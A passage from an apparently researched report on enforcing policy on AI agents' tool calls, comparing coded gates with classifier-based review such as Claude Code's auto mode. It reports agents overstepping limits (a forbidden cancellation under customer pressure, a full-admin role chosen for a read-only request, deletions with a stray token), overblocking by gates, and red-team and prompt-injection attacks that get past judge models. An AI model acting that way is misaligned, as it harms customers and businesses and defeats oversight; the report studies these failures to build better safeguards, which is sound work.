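After correcting the rules, Winston and colleagues tested the gate on the airline tasks with GPT-4.1. The share of the agent's database changes that were invalid fell from about half without the gate to 29% with it, but the agent also made fewer correct changes, and overall success stayed about the same. The main benefit was consistency. Requiring four successes in a row instead of one reduced the success rate by 40% without the gate and by 26% with it.

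### Do newer models still need gates?

OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so both are old. Several other 2026 studies used the same airline tasks with different models. The table adds results from FORGE and from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), which tested a gate with 16 rules. Each figure is the average success rate for a single attempt. The studies used different simulated customers and rules, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

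| Study | Agent's model | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 54.0% |
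| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 73.0% | 75.5% |

GPT-5.2 improved in two separate studies with different gates, which makes its uncertain result in the first study more believable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-35B hardly changed.

The likely reason is that some models seldom break the rules even without a gate. Zhang and colleagues checked conversations without a gate against their rules and found at least one violation in 24% of those with Qwen3-235B, but only 3.5% with Qwen3.6-35B. The smaller model had the lower rate, so size doesn't predict how much a model needs a gate. Most of the smaller model's mistakes were wrong details in calls that the policy allowed, such as the wrong flight or payment method, which their gate can't detect.

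FORGE's results follow the same pattern. Its gate blocked at least one call in 33 of 150 combinations of task and model, and success on these rose from 38.6% without the gate to 69.7% with it. In the other 117, success was 84.8% either way.

Even a model that rarely breaks the rules can break them in cases that matter. Qwen3.6-35B made 7 forbidden changes in 200 conversations without the gate and none with it. The difference barely affects the success rate, but if each change were a $5,000 refund, a company would probably want to stop all seven.

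He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, found violations in newer models too. They ran each model once on the 50 airline tasks with only the policy in its prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules 11 times and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 29 times. With a gate, neither model broke any rules.

These zeros show only that the gates worked as written and that the agents didn't get around them. In all of these studies, the same rules determine what the gate blocks and what counts as a violation. If a rule is missing, the gate lets the violation through and the count leaves it out.

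The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these, and they may attempt fewer violations.

Gates can also make a capable agent less reliable. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested ToolGuard, a system from *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) that, like *NOMOS*, turns written policies into code. With ToolGuard, the share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 52% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

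Sonnet had little to gain from ToolGuard because it already refused every time in 23 of the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse the request. In the 26 tasks that required a change to the database, ToolGuard blocked so many legitimate calls that the number of tasks Sonnet completed every time fell from 13 to 5.

Kang and colleagues were comparing ToolGuard with their own checker, so they weren't neutral. But the baggage gate shows that this kind of overblocking is easy to produce. Kang and colleagues also estimate that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure or the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a booking, so code that receives only the tool call can't check them.

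### Instructions, reminders and hard blocks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better instructions could replace gates in code. They gave Qwen3-235B the same rules in four different ways, over 100 conversations each. The policy was in the prompt every time.

| How the rules reached the agent | Forbidden changes made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 26 | 39% |
| Tool results also show what the rules allow for that record | 4 | 52% |
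| A forbidden call returns a warning, but runs if the agent repeats it | 8 | 49% |
| A forbidden call never runs | 0 | 54% |

Showing the agent the relevant facts at the right moment prevented most violations and raised success almost as much as the hard block. The success rates in the last three rows are too close to tell apart. For low-stakes actions, a reminder like this may be enough, and it can't wrongly block a valid action.

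The remaining violations show why it isn't enough for privileged actions. In one of the four, the agent made a change after being told in the tool result that it was not permitted. The version with warnings failed more often. Agents repeated nine of the calls they had been warned about, and eight of these still broke a rule. One agent acknowledged that a reservation didn't qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation.

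A gate that an agent can override fails if a customer pressures the agent into overriding it. The hard block prevented this because the agent had no way to override it.

### What agents do after a refusal

A gate can stop a bad call without helping the agent complete the task. In one airline task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent repeatedly met the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Winston and colleagues limit this repetition by allowing three new attempts before the agent has to return to the user.

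Stronger models can usually still complete the task after a gate blocks an action. With FORGE, agents did so in 52 of the 68 airline conversations where the gate had blocked something, and in 108 of 131 in retail. Sometimes completing the task only required explaining why the customer couldn't have the change they requested.

The content of the refusal also matters. *LEANGUARD* tested five mostly small Qwen models on τ²-bench with two kinds of refusal message, a bare notice that the call hadn't run and a fuller one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions with the bare notice, compared with 144 blocked calls while attempting 104 actions with the fuller message.

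| Message after a blocked call | Blocked actions the agent later completed properly | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 72.7% |
| The call didn't run | 5.5% | 68.9% |
| The same, with the rule and a hint | 9.1% | 70.9% |

The bare refusal reduced task success by more than chance would easily explain, but with the hint, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* also gave reasons for their refusals, so some of the gain may have come from the explanations rather than from blocking the actions.

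Software can sometimes correct a call instead of only blocking it. *LEANGUARD* blocked 252 calls because of a wrong value. For 88 of them, a search found a nearby call that the rules allow, usually in about two milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the correction directed a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so nobody knows yet how agents or customers would have responded to the corrections.

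He et al. built a system that has the model write a plan before it acts, checks the plan against the rules, and asks for repairs if it finds a violation. If the gate later blocks a call, the agent can look up the remaining steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% of the airline tasks without a violation when it had only the policy, and 88% with the plan and the gate. The cost per task rose from about $0.32 to $0.80, largely because the system writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

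With the plans but no gate, GPT-5.4-mini still broke the rules 12 times and Gemini 3 Flash 22 times, because some plans had passed only part of the check and an agent can depart from even a correct plan. Adding the gate reduced violations to zero for both models.

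## Can a model's judgement replace the coded check?

The gates in those tests guarded a handful of tools with known arguments. A coding agent can type any command a programmer could, and nobody can write conditions for every one. Some products therefore have a classifier review the agent's actions, as Claude Code does in *auto mode*. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Version 2.1.283 extended the change to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

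### The case for code

AWS built its gateway on the principle that a model that might break a limit shouldn't also enforce it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from September 2026, argues that a classifier isn't enough, although it seems to satisfy this principle by being a separate model with its own instructions. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, had assessed a number of agents over six months. The most common safeguard was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. The team routinely got past both. The judge is also a language model, so a story that persuades the agent that a request is legitimate may also persuade the judge.

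NVIDIA's team recommends deterministic controls outside the model as the first line of defence. These include limits on who can use the agent, an isolated environment for running commands, and a network that blocks every connection not on an approved list. Where network limits existed, they slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable. But NVIDIA doesn't report how often a judge failed, and it acknowledges that newer models can be harder to manipulate.

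It also criticises lists of permitted commands. A coding agent has to run tests and install packages, and both execute other code, so a list that includes them can permit almost anything. NVIDIA still recommends a strict list where an agent needs a command line, but only inside an isolated environment.

The weaknesses two models share depend partly on what the second model reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier. It also removes tool results, so an instruction planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

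When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's explanations and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching unauthorised actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest unauthorised actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that job ID or invented it.

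### How auto mode decides

Code makes the first decisions, and the classifier reviews only what is left:

1. **Deny rules** block any call that matches them. They apply in every mode, Anthropic notes, including the one that skips permission prompts.
2. **Ask rules** pause the agent until the user approves the call.
3. **Allow rules** let matching calls run without review. So does a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, and some routine work inside the project also skips the classifier. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the classifier would otherwise never see the most dangerous commands.
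4. **The classifier** reviews everything else. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, a second stage reasons about the call and can overrule it.
5. **Manual approval** returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask, Claude Code ends the session.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion and switching off logs, as well as a few exceptions. These rules are negative control. On consent, the instructions are closer to positive control, because anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Similarly, the only destinations the classifier trusts by default are the working directory and the online repositories connected to it, according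 to Anthropic.

Auto mode also fails closed. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the call, whereas a broken hook lets it continue by default.

The classifier is instructed never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But the classifier still has to recognise the action, so the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will be blocked. The other block rules are weaker still, since a developer can add an exception that overrides the company's rule. Anthropic warns that this arrangement is "not a hard policy boundary" and directs administrators to the coded deny rules.

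A classifier's main advantage is that it can stop an action that no specific rule covers. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A coded gate could have caught it only if someone had recorded which roles suit which requests. The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent used a token from an unrelated file, also resembles the behaviour Anthropic designed the classifier to block.

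### The people it replaced

Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve each command. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read a plan more closely than one command in a long series.

People also respond to prompts by switching them off. A user who is tired of approving Python scripts can write an allow rule for Python, and the agent can then do anything a Python script can do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic writes that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python.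 It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or of those with rules, so the share of active users with nearly unlimited rules was either about 48% or about 24%.

A permission system that starts with default deny can drift towards default allow, because each broad allow rule saves the user many interruptions and no one has to remove it later. A quarter of interactive sessions skipped permission checks from the start.

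To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown:

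| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so a tired reviewer adds almost nothing.

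The gap is too large to be chance, but the test favoured the classifier in some ways. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than a developer would. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes look reasonable. A gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study.

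Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. It had a model grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode. If users kept manual approval for riskier jobs, those sessions would contain more harm even if both checks were equally good. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

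### What the classifier misses

The March post gives error rates for each stage of the classifier. The 52 "overeager" actions came from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | false blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | missed violations | 6.6% | 17% |
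| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | missed violations | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets through more actions that are dangerous, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm those actions do. Suppose one action in a thousand is overeager and a false block costs $1. The second stage then saves about 8 cents per action in false blocks, but its extra misses cost more than that if the average missed action does more than about $780 of harm. A company might use both stages for everyday commands and only the cautious first stage for commands where a mistake would be expensive.

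With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might have treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A coded approval that must match the exact call, like the one in Lambert's assistant, doesn't depend on this kind of interpretation.

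Vague requests make the problem much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files, in an environment with similar items that belonged to other people or to production. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe changes that the agent attempted. Some of these got through because the classifier didn't review certain kinds of change, which made up 36.8% of all changes. Among the changes it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

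Ji and colleagues stress that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic had warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear.

A later study shows why the rates were so high. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code. The three classifiers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the benchmark counted as forbidden. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. For example, one request asked the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets, but the benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete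 only the user's own files, a restriction that nobody had told the agent or the classifier about.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again.

| Classifier | Missed violations, before → after | False blocks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
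| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Misses and false blocks both fell, though the drop in Codex's false blocks could be chance. Changing the model usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When the researchers gave Claude Code's requests to Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, it refused all 197 that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

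The classifier never received the rule, but under positive control it shouldn't need the rule to block the deletion. Nothing had shown that the user authorised deleting a colleague's files, and that alone would be a reason to stop and ask. The difficulty, as the high false-block rates show, is that legitimate deletions often looked just as poorly authorised before the sentence was added.

The remaining errors are more troubling for anyone who wants a classifier to enforce a written limit. In one run with the added sentence, Codex's classifier rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions low for authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. A coded check of the owner's name would have blocked any of these that involved another person's files, however small the change.

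The extra sentence also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs of the tasks, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action, so the classifiers had none to catch.

### Deliberate attacks

These experiments involved honest users, while NVIDIA's main concern is attackers. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode over two weeks, then improved the classifier. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the second test included some attacks Anthropic had never seen.

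In a separate test, Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without it.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access, and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Although the two modes may differ in other ways, the reviewing model probably stopped many attacks that had already misled the agent, but it also let a substantial number through.

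### Compared with rules in code

Anthropic's studies compare the classifier with a tired human or with no check at all. They don't compare it with a narrow coded gate, which is the alternative a company would consider for a privileged action.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison in *Ajar*. For 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work, they generated thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need, such as paying a stranger or changing the wrong standing order. They then tested whether each guardrail would allow these calls. A guardrail's score is the share it allowed, weighted by harm. An irreversible payment, for example, counts 27 times as much as a harmless read.

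| What decides | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Code: a list of permitted tools | 36% | 100% |
| Model: Claude Code's auto mode | 30% | not measured |
| Model: Permission Assistant, which judges each call against the user's request | 8% | 96% |
| Code: a list of permitted tools with their exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% |

The most and least permissive rows both describe coded checks. An allowlist of tool names that includes a payment tool allows a payment to anyone. Restricting the tool's arguments as well matters far more than choosing between code and a model.

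The table is somewhat unfair to both sides. Sharma and colleagues wrote the exact list from the benchmark's answer key, which no company would have in advance. Auto mode was designed for coding and aims to block dangerous actions, not every unneeded one. Its score covers only the calls that the agent could be induced to propose. Harmless calls don't explain the result, since tripling the weight of the most harmful ones lowered the score to 28%. Because auto mode was permissive, it interfered little with the agents' work. They completed 89.0% of the tasks with it and 92.4% without it.

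In the study, two runs of auto mode on identical input agreed on about 95% to 96% of calls, so roughly one decision in twenty changed. This nondeterminism makes it hard to promise an auditor that a particular payment would always be blocked.

A coded check has no advantage over a model's judgement if it lacks the relevant facts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested approval systems on 682 coding tasks in which a careless agent could do harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks without any approval, in 15.0% with CARE, a checker based mostly on coded rules, and in 14.8% with auto mode. The test used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's own. Both systems judge a command by its text, which may not show what the command will do. For example, a command that normally clears temporary files can delete source code in a project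 with a different configuration.

Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network connection. Code records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, and a model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7%. A second test paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used the same command. The model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it couldn't see the effects, and 1.0% when it could.

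Rehearsing an action works only if the system can undo its effects. Rehearsing a refund would send the money, unless the payment provider offered a test mode.

### Using both

Claude Code's decision order already combines the two approaches, and Qwen Code's is similar. Like Claude Code, Qwen Code applies deny rules before the classifier and suspends very broad allow rules, according to its documentation page *Auto Mode*.

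For its refund tool, the shop could keep the four enabling conditions in code and have a classifier read the conversation for signs of fraud. A refund would run if and only if:

(every coded condition is shown to hold) ∧ (the classifier doesn't object)

Even if a customer fooled the classifier, the refund would still have to meet all four conditions. If the classifier could approve a refund that failed a condition, the customer could get that refund just by fooling the classifier.

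Adding a second check can block more legitimate refunds, but it can also catch bad ones that the first check misses. If the coded gate wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate refunds and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4%, together they block up to 1.4%. If the gate misses 10% of bad refunds and the classifier misses 17%, only 1.7% get past both, provided their mistakes are independent. They won't be independent when both checks lack the same fact, such as a payment reversal that nobody recorded.

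In Claude Code, a call that matches a narrow allow rule skips the classifier. Unlike the shop's conditions, the rule is sufficient on its own, so the classifier can't catch a mistake in it. Deny rules carry less risk of this kind, because the classifier still reviews the calls they fail to match.

For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". An ask rule can enforce that review, for example by stopping the agent before every production deployment.

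But Anthropic's own study shows that an approval prompt doesn't ensure careful review. Even early in a session, before fatigue had built up, the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so asking less often may not be enough. Users were more willing to reject plans, so it may help to show them what the agent intends to change, and why, before asking for approval.

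## Who writes the conditions, and which rules resist being coded?

Someone has to write a condition before a gate can check it. The shop's four refund conditions were easy to write because the call and the current records contain the information needed to check them. Any two people looking up an order's amount, owner and date would agree on whether it qualified. But the shop's policy might also allow staff to make "reasonable" exceptions, or require them to act in the customer's interest, and no database field records whether an exception is reasonable or an action is in the customer's interest.

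For agents with a narrow job, code can probably check most of the rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks for such agents and found that code could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly validating a call before it runs. Kang and colleagues' estimate for the airline was much lower, but they assumed code that receives only the tool call, and they also counted rules about the conversation.

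The 74% figure doesn't apply to agents in general. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85% contained no verifiable requirements. Most of these gave the agent no rules, and the rest gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. One of the three benchmarks they analysed also lacked a policy, so they had GPT-5.2 draft one with 88 rules, and a hospital's own rules may well be vaguer than those.

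### Precise rules and firm enforcement

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts policies by how precise their definitions are and how firmly the system enforces them. Enforcement is "hard" if code decides and "soft" if a model does. The table applies these two scales to a few rules, mostly Baracaldo's examples.

| | Soft enforcement | Hard enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | A prompt tells the agent not to touch the production database | An access-control system refuses the agent's connection to that database |
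| Vague rule | A trained classifier looks for hateful speech | Possible only after someone makes the rule precise, for example as a list of forbidden words |

Baracaldo warns mainly about the top left cell, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Any rule can go into a prompt, so a company can easily leave a precise rule there when code could have enforced it. She doesn't object to describing the rule in the prompt as well, since that helps the agent plan. For a rule like "don't flatter the user", soft enforcement is currently the best option.

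The framework takes each rule's definition as given, but a company can often change it. The shop could replace "reasonable exceptions" with "up to $50, within 60 days, once a year per customer", which a gate can enforce, and send everything else to staff. The shop loses some discretion this way. For example, a loyal customer whose $55 shirt fell apart on day 31 now has to wait for a person.

### Compiling a written policy

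*NOMOS* automates much of this rewriting. It turns a policy document into rules in four steps:

1. Code splits the document into clauses.
2. A model turns each clause into candidate rules. It can only say "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed list, and it goes through the document five times.
3. Code checks whether each candidate can work with the tools that exist, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
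4. Code keeps the candidates that most of the five passes produced, merges duplicates, and stores each rule with the sentence it came from.

People still write the fixed list of 34 conditions, which covers three customer-service domains. Each condition, such as whether a ticket is basic economy, needs code that looks up the answer. The model only matches the policy's sentences to these conditions and to the tools they should guard.

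Step 3 is necessary because the model's rules often can't work. For example, the retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. The check removed those two tools from the rule. Another candidate rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. These checks need only the list of tools with their arguments and two small tables about the conditions, whereas Cedar's analysis needs a logical solver.

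The airline policy produced 79 candidate rules and 10 final ones, and the retail policy produced 53 candidates and 5 final rules. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, but 29 of the airline candidates and 7 of the retail ones had defects like these. In a separate trial without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

The researchers tested the rules on τ²-bench with a small open model, gemma-4-26B, as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of rules they had written by hand, so that the gate was not judged by its own rules.

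| | Changes that broke the policy, no gate → gate | Tasks completed, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

Chance could explain either change in task completion. The high violation rates without a gate depend partly on a strict reading, in which the customer has to confirm every change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%.

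In each domain, only one compiled rule is an enabling condition, which requires that the customer has confirmed the change. This rule accounted for 61% of the blocks in the airline test and 84% in retail. The other rules are prohibitions, so a call goes through if a fact is missing or the compiler overlooked a clause.

*NOMOS* also compares the gate with a model that reads the whole conversation before each change, as in Kang and colleagues' *PolicyGuard*. In the researchers' own reimplementation, this verifier completed about as many airline tasks as the gate (47.2% against 47.6%), but conversations took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate needed none. The case for compiling the rules therefore rests on speed and cost here. The verifier did notably worse only when the researchers ran it on a local model, where it completed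 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% for the gate.

### What the compiler left out

The compiler found no candidate rules in two of the eight sections of the airline policy and four of the twelve sections of the retail policy. Some of the requirements it missed would have been easy to code. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke one of two requirements that had no compiled rule: refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card, and customers can't exchange an item for the same item. The researchers had coded both requirements for their own checker.

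Other rules are hard for anyone to code. The airline's agent must list the details of a change before the customer agrees to it. Code can detect the customer's "yes", but it can't easily verify that the agent's list was complete and accurate, and even the hand-written checker omits this part.

"The user asked for this change" is another rule that is hard to code. The researchers wrote security policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads, and one policy requires that the user has requested each change. The coded version checks only whether the user requested any change, partly by searching the user's messages for words such as "update" or "pay". In one travel task, the user had asked the agent to send an email. The gate counted that as a request for a change and let the agent add a calendar event that the attacker wanted.

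A stricter condition requires the target of the action, such as the recipient or web address, to appear in the user's own messages. In the Slack tasks, this reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to none, but the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack users ask for things like a summary of the article Bob posted, and the agent finds the link in Bob's message, just as it would find an attacker's link. In banking, where users usually name the payee or have paid them before, a similar rule reduced success on legitimate tasks only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

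### A new policy for every task

One fixed rule for all Slack requests is either too loose or too strict, because the right link depends on what the user asked for. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, therefore have a model write a new policy for each task:

1. Before the agent starts, the model receives the user's request and the tools' documentation. It sees no emails, web pages or other material that an attacker could have written.
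2. It writes a policy that lists the permitted sequences of tool calls and limits their arguments. A second model call looks for mistakes and corrects them.
3. Code checks every call the agent proposes against the policy. If it blocks one, it tells the agent which condition failed.
4. If the request refers to other instructions, such as a to-do list, the policy leaves a gap. The model fills it after the agent has fetched the list.

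For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy makes the agent read the invoices first, then lets it pay only Acme and only the amount on the invoice. In general:

allow a call if and only if (the calls so far, followed by this one) form the start of a permitted sequence

This is positive control with default deny, even though the agent's work is too varied for anyone to list the permitted actions in advance. It resembles the exact list that worked well in Sharma and colleagues' tests but doesn't need an answer key.

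Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that the attacker controls the agent completely and can fool any model that a policy consults about untrusted text. A policy counted as blocking an attack only if no sequence of actions it permitted would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
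|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (short tasks, four models) | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 212 | 32% | 65% |

On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks with four models, Sapien blocked between 62.5% and 85% of attacks. The gap between the two methods is wider on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task needs, so only limits on the order and arguments of tool calls can stop them.

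The policies had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. Agents finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy, and their success rate on Toolathlon stayed within 4% of the original. Writing the policy takes time, though. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, and policy writing accounted for about two-thirds of the total time on AgentDojo's short tasks.

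Most of the remaining attacks concern content. In one, the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire". The agent uses the right tool to write to the right file, and only someone who reads the summary can see that it is false. Sapien can use a model to check whether a summary is faithful, but the test assumes that an attacker can fool that model.

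A shop couldn't use Sapien as its only gate, because Sapien's policy enforces what the user asked for. If a customer requests a refund on a year-old order, the model would presumably write a policy that permits exactly that refund. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien doesn't evaluate the request itself. The shop would still need its own conditions, and a refund should run only if it meets those conditions and passes Sapien's policy.

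### Where the model's judgement went

In both systems, code makes the final decision, but a model has already decided what the rule means. Because the model interprets the rule before the action instead of during it, the decisions are repeatable and people have something to review. The decisions can still be wrong, since, as *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) notes, "determinism is not the same as correctness".

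During development, *NOMOS* compiled a telecom policy that told agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time agents should send them. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. It had passed every check in step 3 because the condition and the tool both existed.

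People also miss exceptions when they turn a policy into code. The airline policy says that basic economy flights can't be modified, but another clause lets those passengers change cabin. The compiled rule blocked cabin changes too, and at least four of 15 sampled refusals were wrong for this reason. The researchers' hand-written checker contained the same mistake, so it counted the permitted cabin changes as violations.

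If a classifier misses 5% of forbidden requests, independently each time, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through. A coded rule gives ten identical requests the same answer, so they all fail or, if the rule has a hole, all succeed. Until it is fixed, such a hole is worse than the classifier's 5% miss rate, but one correction closes it.

Ravindran and Deochake compared three ways of applying the same policy to the same facts: logic rules, ordinary Python code and a language model. All three judged 20 test scenarios correctly. When they removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt but kept the facts, it got only 15 right. When they removed the Python code's rules about combinations of actions, it got 16 right. One such rule stops an agent from reading a customer database and then posting an update to an outside service, although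 either action would be allowed alone.

In this test, having the right rule mattered more than which method applied it. The perfect scores are weak evidence, because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. The three methods disagreed on a different task, deciding which of 16 tools to admit. With the fullest evidence, the Python code caught all eight malicious tools but also rejected five of the eight harmless ones. The logic rules and the model each caught seven malicious tools and rejected two harmless ones.

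### Two failures in a bank's agent

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, from August 2026, describes a demonstration banking agent that needed both kinds of control. The bank required verified authorisation before anyone could read or change a sensitive customer's data. A correct, tested gate enforced this for deposit accounts. Developers later added loans, brokerage and client records, but none of those services called the gate.

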